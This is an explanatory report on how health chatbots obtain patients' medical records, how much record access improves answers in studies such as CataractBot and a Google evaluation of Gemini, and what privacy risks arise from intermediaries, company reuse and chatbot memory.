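# Privacy and Personalisation in Health Chatbots: Sharing Part of a Medical Record and the Limits of All-or-Nothing Consent

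## What is a personalised health chatbot, and how does it get a patient's records?

A health chatbot is a conversational program that answers questions about health. Most now run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce fluent replies. Some are general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot, which people also use for recipes and tax forms. Hospitals and start-ups build others for a single job, such as answering patients' questions before an operation.

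If a woman asks what a potassium reading of 5.4 means, any of these programs can explain the normal range and list common causes of a high result. A personalised answer uses facts about her, such as that she takes spironolactone, a drug that can raise potassium, and that her last reading was 4.6.

Most such facts are in the patient's medical record, the file a healthcare provider keeps on her, with diagnoses, medicines, test results and clinicians' notes. Someone who has seen a family doctor, two hospitals and a physiotherapist has several of these files, and perhaps none is complete. A personal health record is a copy of health data that the patient holds or manages, often gathered from several providers. The US government's guide *Can I keep my own personal health records (PHR)?* describes two forms. Patients fill in a standalone record from their own papers and memories. A "tethered" record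 takes its data from the system of a hospital or health plan, and the patient opens it through a secure website called a patient portal.

The more of a patient's record a chatbot can read, the more closely it can fit its answers to the patient. But sharing more of the record also gives other people more data that they could store, reuse, leak, or mine for facts the patient meant to keep private. The practical questions are how much of the record a patient has to share to get a useful answer, and whether the patient gets to decide.

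### Four routes for the data

The simplest way for a patient to share health information with a chatbot is to type it. According to OpenAI's help page *Health in ChatGPT*, users can ask health questions without connecting anything. The patient reveals one fact at a time and can stop at any point, but she has to know which facts matter. Sayres, Chen and colleagues (2026), in the Google Research study *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI*, point out that users may not know to mention the most relevant context. For instance, what a fast heartbeat means can depend on the rest of the patient's history.

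Uploading a document partly solves that problem. A patient photographs a lab report or attaches a discharge letter, and the chatbot reads details she might have left out or copied wrongly. But the chatbot also receives everything else on the page. A letter about a knee operation may list every current medicine, an old psychiatric diagnosis, a date of birth and a hospital number, and few people black these out before uploading it.

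A connected record is one the chatbot retrieves from a provider or health app through a link the user has authorised. The link stays open, whereas uploading a letter shares only that letter. OpenAI says ChatGPT can give "proactive updates" when new medical records arrive, so a patient who connects a hospital account in March is also agreeing to share the results of a June test, unless she disconnects first.

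The remaining route is chatbot memory, which stores facts about a user and reuses them in later conversations. A remark about insomnia in a chat about work schedules can shape an answer about medicines weeks later. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of the memories that ChatGPT had stored about its users, found health-related information in the memories of 35% of participants, and found that the software played a disproportionate part in selecting what to save. People may not expect a chatbot to keep such information. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of users in the Global South, describes how people treat a health exchange with ChatGPT as a passing consultation, while the memory function turns it into lasting traits in a profile.

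Information can also pass between these routes. OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026) allows conversations that use connected accounts to create memories if the user has memory switched on, although the help page says memories are not created directly from the synced data. Information about a test result can therefore be stored in memory once the user has talked about it.

### From the patient portal to the model

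Data that a user types or uploads goes straight to the chatbot company. A connected record usually passes first through an intermediary, a business that collects records from many providers and puts them into a common form. For Claude, the intermediary is a start-up called HealthEx (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic unveils Claude for Healthcare, expands life science features*).

The user turns on the HealthEx connector inside Claude, verifies her identity and links her patient-portal logins. HealthEx then fetches the records from each provider and merges them. No records need to reach Claude at this stage. When she asks a health question, Claude sends HealthEx a request through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking AI models to outside data sources. The request covers the categories most likely to be relevant, such as medicines, allergies, recent lab reports or doctors' notes. HealthEx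 returns those portions, and Claude reads them alongside the question to answer it. If it is unclear which records are relevant, Claude can ask whether the user wants to look further back in her history.

Anthropic's *HealthEx* page lists the functions a chatbot can use to request a patient's records. Medications, lab results, vital signs, allergies, immunisations, conditions and care plans each have their own function, and there are two more for retrieving health records in general and searching them. To answer a question about whether two drugs interact, the chatbot could call only the functions for medications and allergies.

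ChatGPT works somewhat differently. The user searches for her provider, signs in with that provider, consents, and waits for the data to sync, which may take a few minutes, or longer for a large history. OpenAI then holds a synced copy that ChatGPT can use in any later conversation if the user's permissions allow it. For the first version of the service, OpenAI chose b.well as an intermediary. In announcing the deal, b.well (2026) described a network reaching more than 2.2 million providers and 320 health plans, laboratories and other sources. The network uses FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard format and set of interfaces for exchanging data between health systems. b.well's software cleans and combines the records before they reach a language model. It handles free text, such as progress notes and discharge summaries, as well as structured fields, such as blood-pressure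 readings.

Signing in to a separate portal for each provider is tedious, and the industry is moving towards finding records by identity instead. Users of Microsoft's Copilot Health verify their identity with biometrics and government identification and then give permission, according to HLTH's *HealthEx and Microsoft Partner to Integrate Personal Health Records into Copilot Health* (2026). HealthEx retrieves the records partly through direct FHIR links and partly through TEFCA, the Trusted Exchange Framework and Common Agreement. The Assistant Secretary for Technology Policy's *TEFCA and You* (2024) explains that the US health department created the framework to streamline how patients and doctors share electronic health information. b.well's chief executive described a similar plan in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health to connect data from health apps, medical records*.

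Once an intermediary has assembled a patient's record, sending it elsewhere takes little effort. HIT Consultant reports that people who already keep their records in HealthEx's "wallet" can share them with Muse, Meta's AI agent, through a single authorisation and no further portal logins. This is convenient, but it also removes several of the steps at which a patient might have stopped to think.

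### Sharing everything, something or nothing

Three terms describe how much say the patient has. Suppose a man wants a chatbot to explain his cholesterol result, but his hospital file also covers a course of antidepressants and treatment for alcohol dependence.

Under all-or-nothing consent, the app lets him share either his whole file or none of it. To get help with his cholesterol, he must also disclose his alcohol treatment.

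Selective sharing means that the patient passes on only part of his record. He might share his cholesterol results and current medicines, but not the notes from the addiction clinic.

Granular control refers to settings that let patients share only part of their medical record. An app might give them separate switches for lab results, medicines and clinicians' notes, or let them exclude records from one clinic or everything before 2020. Products vary widely in how much of this control they offer.

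Requesting records by category, as Claude does, is different from granular control. A chatbot might fetch only medicines and allergies to answer a question. This is data minimisation, which means using only the data a task needs. It reduces what the model reads for that question, but the software chooses the data, and the man may still have authorised access to the entire file.

### How many people do this

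More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), and Microsoft reports well over 50 million health questions a day across its consumer products. Neither figure measures how many users shared medical data.

The best evidence on how many people give chatbots their medical information comes from polls in the United States. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults in late February and early March and found that 32% had used AI for information or advice about physical or mental health in the past year. Of those users, 41% had put personal medical information such as test results or doctors' notes into an AI tool, which is 13% of all adults and 19% of those under 30. Among all adults, 77% said they were very or somewhat concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI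 tools. So did 65% of the people who had shared theirs, though only a quarter of that group were "very concerned".

The 13% mostly reflects people sharing documents or pasting text, because KFF ran the poll months before OpenAI made its record connections generally available to US users in July. The figure comes from a subgroup of 458 AI health users and has a margin of error of six percentage points.

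Later surveys suggest a similar number of users. In June, Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reported that 34% of US adults ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, based on a sample of 3,488. One adult in five used them to understand lab results, a task that gives people a reason to share the results themselves. Among users, 29% would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable. Use was more common among college graduates (44%) than among people with a high-school education or less (23%). A separate KFF (2026) poll in May found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

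### The CataractBot study

Polls show both unease about health chatbots and use of them, but they do not show what people want from a particular chatbot when better answers would require their records. *CataractBot* (Ramjee, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reports views on this question from patients, relatives and doctors at Sankara Eye Hospital in Bangalore, India. Between November 2023 and January 2024, the researchers gave a chatbot to 19 people facing cataract surgery and 30 attendants, the people who accompany patients. Four doctors and two patient coordinators, who handle scheduling and similar matters, took part as experts.

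The bot ran on WhatsApp and took typed or spoken questions in five languages. For each question about medicine or logistics, the software found the most relevant passages in a collection of hospital documents, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote an answer from them. A doctor or coordinator approved or corrected the answer afterwards. If the documents did not contain an answer, the bot replied that it did not know.

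The team chose not to connect the bot to patient records or the hospital's scheduling system because they worried that language models can memorise personal details from training data and later reproduce them. This risk arises when someone trains a model on the records. A model that only reads a record while composing an answer does not memorise it, although the operator may keep the conversation and train on it later.

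This design limited what the bot could answer. It replied "I don't know" to 57 of the 343 messages that patients and their attendants sent, and participants complained about these replies. In 36 messages, people asked when the surgery or discharge would take place, which the bot could not find out. One person wanted to know whether the anaesthetic would be general or local. An attendant asked whether it was safe to put off the operation until February. The bot could not tell, and the doctor who stepped in wrote only that the patient should come in for a check. The attendant was annoyed because the patient had already had a full eye examination and another visit would take two or three hours. The experts also lacked information. One doctor could not advise on what to eat before surgery without knowing whether the patient had diabetes or high blood pressure.

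Missing records caused only some of the bot's "I don't know" replies. *Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment* (Sachdeva, Ramjee and colleagues, 2024) describes a 24-week deployment of the same bot with 318 patients and attendants. Questions about the individual patient accounted for 29.38% of the "I don't know" replies, and gaps in the hospital's documents accounted for 37.5%. Many of the questions that needed personal data needed very little of it. For example, a chatbot can tell someone when to arrive for surgery using one line from the hospital's schedule, without access to their diagnosis.

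In the interviews for the first study, participants disagreed about whether the bot should have had access to their records. Eight expected precise, personalised answers, had little concern for privacy, and found the generic replies slightly disappointing. Some people did not think of their medical data as private; one attendant said that everyone has common health issues. Three participants, all with master's degrees, were glad that the bot could not access their records. One of them feared that outside companies would extract the data and use it for advertising. Two others wanted personalisation to be opt-in, so that each person could weigh the benefits against the drawbacks. Five of the six experts favoured linking the bot to patient data, though two doctors doubted that a language model could interpret a complicated record.

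These numbers show a range of opinion but not how common each view is. Ramjee and colleagues interviewed 22 of the 31 patient-attendant groups on the day of surgery and 10 a week afterwards. Three people are far too few to link education with caution. Cataract surgery is also routine and carries little stigma, so people with HIV or a psychiatric diagnosis might be much less relaxed about their records.

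Given this disagreement, Ramjee and colleagues argued that a binary choice between sharing all records and sharing none may not fit individual preferences, and that users should be able to pick the records they consider relevant and acceptable for the bot to read. They suggested letting patients upload chosen documents or type in specific details, and added that people with little literacy or technical experience might need help deciding. Sachdeva and colleagues later proposed connecting the bot to the hospital's patient management system instead. Their proposal included transparency and user control over the data, regular reminders of the risks, and other ways to get an answer for people who would rather not share.

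Both proposals are based on a small interview study and a larger log analysis of an early system, which ran on a model that current ones have long surpassed. Neither team built the controls it recommended, so neither could test whether patients would use them or whether a chatbot that saw only part of a record would answer well enough.

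## How much better are the answers when the chatbot can see the records?

CataractBot sometimes replied "I don't know" because it couldn't see patients' records, but its designers never tested how much access would have improved its answers. In May 2026, Sayres and colleagues published what they believe is the first rigorous test of this question. A language model answered the same health questions with no record, with a short summary of a record, and with the full record, and clinicians and software rated the answers.

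### How the Google study worked

The researchers collected 2,257 questions from three sources. About 880 were short web searches, such as "Is snoring unhealthy?" Another 520 or so came from templates that reflect how people use Google's Gemini chatbot, for example to ask whether a medicine is safe for someone with a particular condition. The remaining 850 were questions that patients had asked their healthcare team by telephone, which the researchers reconstructed from nurses' notes. The searches averaged seven words, and the telephone questions averaged 37.

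The researchers paired each question with the record of a patient who might plausibly have asked it. They drew on 1,945 de-identified records from nine US health systems. Gemini 3.0 Flash, one of Google's language models, then answered every question under three conditions:

- With no record, it saw only the question.
- With the basic summary, it also saw the patient's age, sex, race, past and current diagnoses, and current medicines.
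- With the full record, it saw the clinicians' notes from all the patient's visits, in date order.

The summary averaged 269 words, about one-fiftieth the length of the full record, which averaged 12,921. The researchers meant the summary to represent what a patient could fairly easily tell a chatbot over a few messages. But they generated it from the full record, so it is probably more complete than what most people could recall.

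Raters scored the helpfulness of each answer on a five-point scale, which the researchers turned into numbers: −1 for "not at all helpful", −0.5 for "slightly", 0 for "moderately", 0.5 for "very" and 1 for "extremely". Clinicians in the US and UK rated the answers to 95 of the questions. For the full set, the researchers used "autoraters", language models that score answers against written criteria. Both kinds of rater could see the patient's full record, even when judging an answer Gemini had written without it.

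### What the raters found

When the chatbot had no record, the clinicians gave its answers a mean score of 0.13, a little better than "moderately helpful". The mean rose to 0.53 with the basic summary and 0.49 with the full record, both close to "very helpful". The difference between the summary and the full record could easily be due to chance (p = 0.76).

| Who rated, and which questions | No record | Basic summary | Full record |
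|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, all 95 questions | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Clinicians, 22 web searches | −0.09 | 0.48 | 0.23 |
| Clinicians, 27 chatbot templates | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Clinicians, 46 telephone questions | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Autoraters, the same 95 questions | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Autoraters, all 2,257 questions | 0.17 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

For web searches, the clinicians' mean score was lower with the full record than with the summary, but with only 22 questions, that difference was not statistically significant either.

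The autoraters did score answers based on the full record higher than those based on the summary. On the 95 questions that clinicians also rated, the scores were 0.95 and 0.85, a borderline significant difference (p = 0.039 in one of the paper's analyses and 0.077 in another). Over all 2,257 questions, the difference was statistically significant but small. The clinicians' ratings probably deserve more weight, because the autoraters gave almost every answer that used a record close to the top mark, which left little room to separate good answers from better ones. Still, the clinicians rated only 95 questions, too few to rule out a modest advantage for the full record.

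Clinicians also thought both kinds of record made the answers easier to act on. Their accuracy ratings did not improve significantly, partly because they judged most answers consistent with medical consensus even when Gemini had no record. Their overall harm ratings did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Ratings of one component, the likelihood of harm, improved with the full record (p = 0.034), although the paper's text reports no significant safety difference.

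The design probably makes records look more useful than they would be in daily life. The raters knew the patient's history, and the autoraters were instructed to give a low score to any answer that was safe but entirely generic. Answers written without a record are nearly always generic. No patients rated the answers, and a patient who only wanted to know what a word meant might have been satisfied with a generic answer.

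The researchers also chose questions that suited the records. They kept a web search only if a language model judged that the patient could plausibly have asked it, and they filled in the chatbot templates with conditions and medicines from the record. Sayres and colleagues acknowledge that the results do not apply to questions unrelated to the user's history or asked on behalf of a relative. The patients also had more health problems than most people, averaging about eight chronic conditions each, so their records contained more for a chatbot to use than a healthy 25-year-old's would.

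When Gemini had a record, it also received detailed instructions to answer directly, explain its reasoning and consider other diagnoses; otherwise it received only the question. To check whether the instructions explained the improvement, the researchers gave Gemini similar ones without a record. The autoraters' score rose only from 0.18 to 0.26, so the instructions seem to account for little of the improvement, though clinicians did not rate this extra condition.

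Google employees wrote the paper, and Google builds health chatbots, so it has an interest in showing that records help. But the paper also describes in detail what went wrong when Gemini used records.

### The tachycardia question

One of the questions was "What is the clinical significance of tachycardia?" Tachycardia is a fast heartbeat, usually more than 100 beats a minute at rest. The researchers paired the question with the record of a 16-year-old girl who had a persistently fast heartbeat, unexplained weight loss and chronic fatigue.

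Without her record, Gemini defined the term and explained that a heart beating too fast has less time to fill between beats. It listed possible causes, including dehydration, stress, anaemia, an overactive thyroid and faults in the heart's electrical signals. It suggested that she review her medicines and recent lab results. A clinician rated the answer "slightly helpful" because it did not relate the explanation to her history.

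With the full record, Gemini began with her last visit, when her pulse was 105 and her doctor noted that it was often fast. It said the fast heartbeat might be a clue to the cause of her weight loss and fatigue, and explained why her doctor had ordered thyroid and blood tests. It also told her that a recording of her heart's electrical activity showed a fast but normal rhythm, and that her doctor planned to check again in three months. A clinician rated this answer "extremely helpful".

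The generic answer did include an overactive thyroid and anaemia, the two main possibilities her doctor was investigating. The record made it possible to tell which parts of a long list applied to her. The basic summary already listed the fast heartbeat and weight loss, but the heart recording, the tests and the follow-up plan were in the clinicians' notes.

In another case, the record showed a possible emergency. The question was "How can I stop feeling dizzy?", and the patient was 13 weeks pregnant with a threatened miscarriage, meaning bleeding that may or may not end the pregnancy. The generic answer recommended sitting down and drinking water, and its list of warning signs did not include bleeding. With the basic summary, Gemini advised her to seek care immediately if the bleeding increased or she fainted. The improvement came from a single diagnosis that some women would be reluctant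 to share with a technology company.

### Errors that records introduce

A chatbot that reads a record can also misread it. The most common problem in the Google study was errors about time, such as treating old data as current. Autoraters flagged these errors in 2.79% of answers with the basic summary and 5.74% of answers with the full record. A full record contains years of outdated prescriptions and test results, so the chatbot has more chances to rely on the wrong one.

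For example, a patient asked in November about the results of a culture (a lab test for bacteria) taken the previous Saturday. Gemini correctly replied that the results were not in the record, but it described an abscess and an antibiotic prescription from August as if they were the reason for the new test. The patient should have finished that antibiotic months earlier. In another case, Gemini told a pregnant woman that she was 18 to 19 weeks along, which did not fit any of the dates in her record.

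When Gemini had only the basic summary of a patient's record, it also made up a test result. A woman asked for her mammogram results and for advice about her cancer risk. Gemini told her that a mammogram three days earlier had been negative and described the density of her breast tissue, but her record contained no such result. With the full record, Gemini correctly told her that it could find no results and that her mammogram was overdue. It also pointed out that her sister had developed breast cancer at 43. If she had relied on the first answer, she might have skipped a test she needed.

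Sayres and colleagues found that Gemini tended to invent whole diagnostic histories when a question was about specific results that the summary did not contain. A patient who withholds her test results may therefore get made-up ones instead of being told that the chatbot cannot see them.

Records can also narrow a chatbot's reasoning. When asked "How do you treat skin redness?", Gemini gave an answer that covered only explanations connected with the patient's past diagnoses, such as hand dermatitis and swelling from lymphoedema. Clinicians flagged the answer as potentially harmful because it left out other causes and did not clearly tell the patient to see a doctor. The researchers also saw this problem in a few answers given with the full record. It may be especially likely when a patient with a long history of one illness develops a new one.

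Even when the relevant fact is in the record, the chatbot may miss it, and the patient has then given up some privacy for no benefit. One patient's record noted a possible exposure to syphilis in an earlier year, but Gemini did not mention it when asked about the signs of syphilis.

Some of these errors look fixable. The researchers had a second program revise each answer that the autorater flagged, then ran the autorater again. Among answers that used the full record, errors about time fell from 162 to 4, but invented or misattributed facts fell only from 57 to 23. The same autorater flagged the errors and checked the revisions, so these figures may overstate the improvement.

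Another remedy is to give the model less to read. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) describes a tool that helps clinical researchers extract facts from patients' notes. One patient can have hundreds or thousands of notes. In many of the projects, irrelevant notes slowed the model down and sometimes led to spurious results. But choosing the right notes took clinical and technical staff hours of discussion. A patient choosing from her own notes would probably find it at least as difficult.

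### Facts that people leave out

Several studies suggest that many patients do not tell the chatbot everything it needs to know. If they did, they could avoid connecting a record.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems, from a cold to a brain haemorrhage. Each participant imagined being the patient, named conditions that might explain the symptoms, and decided what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, without knowing which. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted health websites.

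When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People who used the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, which was worse than the control group. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do.

To find out why, the researchers read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 people mentioned more symptoms later, either on their own initiative or in reply to a question from the model.

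Missing information was only part of the problem. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, but many participants left it out of their final answers. A medical record could not have prevented that, and it could not have supplied most of the missing facts either, because these were largely new symptoms that no doctor had written down. The participants were also describing illnesses they had read about, and people may give a fuller account of their own symptoms. All three models are now more than two years old, and newer ones may be better at prompting users for missing details.

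In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) studied people with real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 Fitbit users in the US described their symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of a chatbot. One version used Gemini 2.0 Flash with little guidance and left the user to decide what to mention, as consumer chatbots generally do. The other four drew out more information. Two followed the questions doctors learn to ask about a symptom, such as when it began and what makes it worse, and two chose their own.

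An answer counted as correct if the chatbot's top five suggestions included the diagnosis that the participant later reported getting from a clinician. On average, the four questioning versions were 27.57% more accurate than the version that left the conversation to the user. The two that used doctors' standard questions were right 77.51% of the time and the two that chose their own questions were right 72.07% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. These results come from the 517 participants whose conversations and reported diagnoses clinicians reviewed, and some participants may have misremembered their diagnosis or received the wrong one. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also an old model. But the comparison was randomised and the participants had real complaints, so it is good evidence that asking for more information improves the answer.

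People seem to like these questions too. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 163 participants, who valued a chatbot that asked for more context, even if they had to wait several turns for an answer. In a blinded, randomised comparison, they rated it as more helpful and better tailored to their concerns than an ordinary chatbot. However, they were rating how helpful the answers seemed, and could not always tell whether the answers were correct.

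Questions also help with privacy, because the patient can decide whether to answer each one, but they work only if she knows the answer. Jordan Dale, a hospital physician at Houston Methodist, described patients who came to him with a diagnosis from an AI tool. When he read what they had typed, he sometimes found that they had forgotten to list all their medicines, or he had to ask whether a certain movement made the pain go away (Benton (2026), in *A Houston Methodist physician wants patients using ChatGPT Health*). A connected record could have supplied the missing medicines, but only the patient could have answered the question about pain.

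### How much of the record does a chatbot need?

The clinicians' ratings in the Google study suggest that most of the benefit comes from a small part of the record. That is encouraging for selective sharing, but even the basic summary includes diagnoses and medicines, which are often what people most want to hide. The summary for the man who asked whether snoring is unhealthy listed sleep apnoea (in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep), bipolar disorder, anxiety and nicotine dependence. The sleep apnoea is clearly relevant to his question, and he might reasonably have preferred to share only that.

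Sometimes a good answer depends on the sensitive part of the record. A woman with epilepsy asked for an alternative to Keppra, a seizure medicine, because it made her drowsy and she wanted to drink wine occasionally. Without her record, Gemini suggested other seizure medicines. With the basic summary, it also pointed out that she took Xanax, for anxiety, and Suboxone, for opioid dependence, and warned that the combination could explain her drowsiness and become dangerous with alcohol. If she had left Suboxone out of the summary, she would have lost part of that warning.

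Other questions depend on a detail that a summary leaves out, such as a heart recording or the date of an overdue mammogram, but the chatbot may still not need the full record. To answer the mammogram question, it would have needed the patient's imaging results, her list of screening tests and her family history, but not notes about her sleep apnoea. Sayres and colleagues suggest that selecting the parts of a record relevant to each question could reduce errors, although they did not test this.

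For some tasks a single document may be enough. Jang, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health*, built a small chatbot that explains a hospital discharge note, which summarises a patient's stay and next steps. In one experiment, volunteers who could not see the note spent 15 minutes learning about it from the chatbot, a medical expert or a non-expert, then took a comprehension test. Volunteers learned more from the chatbot, which had only the note to work from, than from the non-experts. The study did not test whether the rest of the patient's record would have helped.

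*Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) comes closer to testing which facts matter most. The researchers removed one category of information at a time from medical exam questions and measured how often language models still chose the right answer. Removing any category lowered accuracy. In the MedQA question set, physical examination findings and test results mattered most. In another set, Medbullets, history-taking mattered most, and test results came fourth of six. Past medical history, which makes up much of a typical record, was not at the top in either set.

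The order changed with the questions, so a fixed rule such as "always share lab results but never past diagnoses" would probably work badly. Exam questions are also a harsh test of withholding information, because their writers include details that point to one correct answer, whereas a real record contains much that is irrelevant to the patient's question.

There is less evidence about the products that people can use now. According to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on 60 cases written by clinicians. They found significant limitations in how well it directed people with acute problems to the right level of care. Because the cases were written for the test, the results show how the chatbot handles a described emergency, not how much a patient's own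 connected record would have improved its advice.

The Google study varied how much of the record Gemini received, but patients never chose what to leave out. A direct test of selective sharing would remove, say, every mention of a psychiatric illness from a set of records and compare the chatbot's answers with those based on the complete records. It would need to include both questions where the illness matters and questions where it does not, and count how often the chatbot guessed at what was missing.

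## What are the privacy risks of giving a chatbot health records?

When a patient connects her record to a chatbot, more organisations may hold it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists five companies that launched health AI products between January and March 2026, all of which get medical records through outside intermediaries. The hospital keeps the original, the intermediary handles a copy in transit, and the chatbot company may keep another. Any of them could misuse the data, lose it or have to hand it to a court. The chatbot may also retain information from the record, pass it to other apps, or display it to anyone who picks up the patient's phone.

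Some of these things have happened, while others are only possible. Even when an incident is known, the evidence can be incomplete. If a company leaves a database open, strangers can read people's health conversations, but the exposure does not prove that anyone read them or that a patient lost a job as a result.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why the same fact can be harmless in one place and damaging in another. Settings such as a clinic, a bank or a family each have norms about who may tell whom what. In her view, sharing information outside its setting breaches privacy when it violates those norms. Judging a case means asking whose information it is, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is and on what terms it is shared.

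Suppose a man tells his doctor that he is depressed. Most people would see nothing wrong with the doctor sending a prescription for antidepressants to a pharmacist. But telling the man's employer would be a breach of privacy, even if the employer never mentioned it and the man kept his job. Privacy in this sense differs from secrecy, because many people can know a fact without any breach.

The theory is harder to apply to chatbots because people have had only a few years to settle what ChatGPT may repeat, compared with centuries for doctors. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* argues that saving a symptom to memory breaks a norm, because the user expected a passing consultation. Yet a patient with a penicillin allergy might be annoyed if she had to mention it every time. Both expectations are reasonable, so a company that applies one rule to all its users will disappoint some of them.

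### Use by the company

The chatbot company itself can reuse the data, most obviously to train new models, which could then memorise it, as CataractBot's designers feared. A model is less likely to memorise one person's lab result than text that appears many times, but a rare disease mentioned alongside a job and a home town could identify someone even without a name. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it promised not to train its foundation models on information people shared there, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. That promise covered only the health feature, not the rest of ChatGPT, and other products have different terms.

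Health data is also valuable for advertising, and an advertiser can learn about someone's health without seeing their record. A pharmacy chain could pay to reach people who ask about diabetes, then guess that anyone who clicks on the advertisement has the condition. Health websites and apps can also contain tracking code that sends companies such as Facebook data on what visitors do.

The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, has accused BetterHelp (online counselling), GoodRx (discounts on medicines) and Cerebral (remote psychiatric care) of giving users' health information to outside companies for advertising. *ai therapy apps and your privacy* (Moen, 2026) lists the commission's orders against the three companies, which date from 2023 and 2024. None of these is a chatbot company, but a health chatbot that made money from advertising would have a similar incentive to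 share users' information.

Employees or contractors may also read conversations, either to grade a sample of the chatbot's answers or to check a conversation that software has flagged, for instance because the user mentioned suicide. Removing the user's name gives limited protection if she has pasted in a discharge letter that describes her job, her family and the date of her operation.

Patients' data can reach an AI company even if they never use a chatbot. In October 2026, Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded patient data to an unapproved AI tool (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data to unapproved AI*). In May, someone working on an approved study at Loma Linda University Health accidentally uploaded a file of patient information to an outside AI platform, and the health system asked the platform to delete it (Healthcare Facilities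 Today, *Loma Linda University Health Experiences Data Breach via AI Tool*). Both incidents are breaches in Nissenbaum's sense, although neither involved hacking.

### Storage in memory

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe. ChatGPT had saved 96% of the memories without an explicit request from the user.

At the time, OpenAI stated in its documentation that it trained ChatGPT not to save sensitive facts, such as health information, unless the user asked. Yet 35% of participants had health facts in their ChatGPT memories. The exact share is uncertain because the researchers used GPT-4o to label the entries, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on average, but ChatGPT clearly did not follow the policy in every case.

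*Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, from September 2026, covers many more people. Two researchers at Rutgers University analysed 179,057 conversations from 1,057 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who had exported their chat histories and donated them in February 2026. There were too many conversations to read by hand, so the researchers used Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. Running it offline meant they did not have to send the chats to another company.

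The model read only what the user had written in each conversation. It put any health information into one of seven categories, such as symptoms or lifestyle, and gave the conversation a risk score:

- 1 (no risk) meant no personal health data.
- 2 (low) meant lifestyle habits, or facts such as age, without an active illness.
- 3 (moderate) meant symptoms or hazards in the user's surroundings.
- 4 (high) meant the name of a hospital, clinic or doctor.
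- 5 (extreme) meant a patient number or similar identifier, or a stigmatised condition such as HIV, mental illness or addiction.

By this method, 21.31% of the conversations contained personal health information, and 3.62% scored 4 or 5. The scores reflect the kind of detail in a conversation, not the chance that someone will use it against the user. For example, a conversation in which a woman names the clinic where she had a flu jab scores higher than one in which she describes weeks of chest pain.

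The instructions may have inflated the count because they required the model to treat any symptom, medicine or test result as the user's own unless the user said otherwise. A daughter's question about her father's insulin could therefore count as her own health data. But other software had already replaced names and places with generic labels, which may have hidden some identifying details from the model.

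To check the results, the two researchers each reviewed the same 200 of the model's decisions. They agreed on whether the model was right in 188 cases and, after discussing the other 12, judged that it was right 94% of the time. This check is useful but not blind, because they reviewed the model's answers and reasoning instead of first labelling the conversations themselves. Most of the errors were between scores 3 and 4, where the researchers drew the line for high risk, so the 3.62% figure is less certain than it looks.

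The researchers also examined 7,051 memory entries from 766 of the users. They searched the message before each entry for phrases such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings. They found no such request for 95.36% of the entries, almost the same share as in the earlier study. Users may still have noticed some of these entries, because ChatGPT sometimes displays a notice when it saves a memory. The notice did not always appear in the researchers' own tests.

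### Does memory make the risk worse?

The researchers argue that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk diagnoses and makes it easier to identify people. Their tables give little support to the claim about diagnoses.

| | Conversations | Memory entries |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 179,057 | 7,051 |
| Labelled as health information | 21.31% | 41.11% |
| High or extreme risk | 3.62% | 3.63% |
| Symptoms, as a share of health entries | 16.02% | 4.31% |
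| Stigmatised conditions, as a share of health entries | 8.13% | 4.66% |
| Hospital or doctor names, as a share of health entries | 8.57% | 6.45% |
| Direct identifiers, as a share of health entries | 1.66% | 2.35% |

High-risk entries made up almost the same share of ChatGPT's saved memories as of conversations, which suggests that ChatGPT did not favour the most sensitive facts when it saved memories. Most of the health entries in memory (62%) were facts such as age or occupation, while symptoms and stigmatised conditions made up a smaller share.

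The results change somewhat when each category is counted as a share of all entries, not just those about health. By this measure, stigmatised conditions were about as common in memory (1.9%) as in conversations (1.7%), while symptoms were still only about half as common in memory. Names of hospitals and doctors were more common in memory (2.7% against 1.8%), and so were direct identifiers (1.0% against 0.4%). The last figure comes from only 68 entries.

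The apparent finding that memory contains twice as much health information as conversations do is doubtful. Of the 2,899 memory entries that the model labelled as health information, it gave at least 1,608 a score of 1, which is meant for entries with no personal health data. Going by the scores instead of the labels, 18.3% of memory entries contained health information, compared with 21.1% of conversations.

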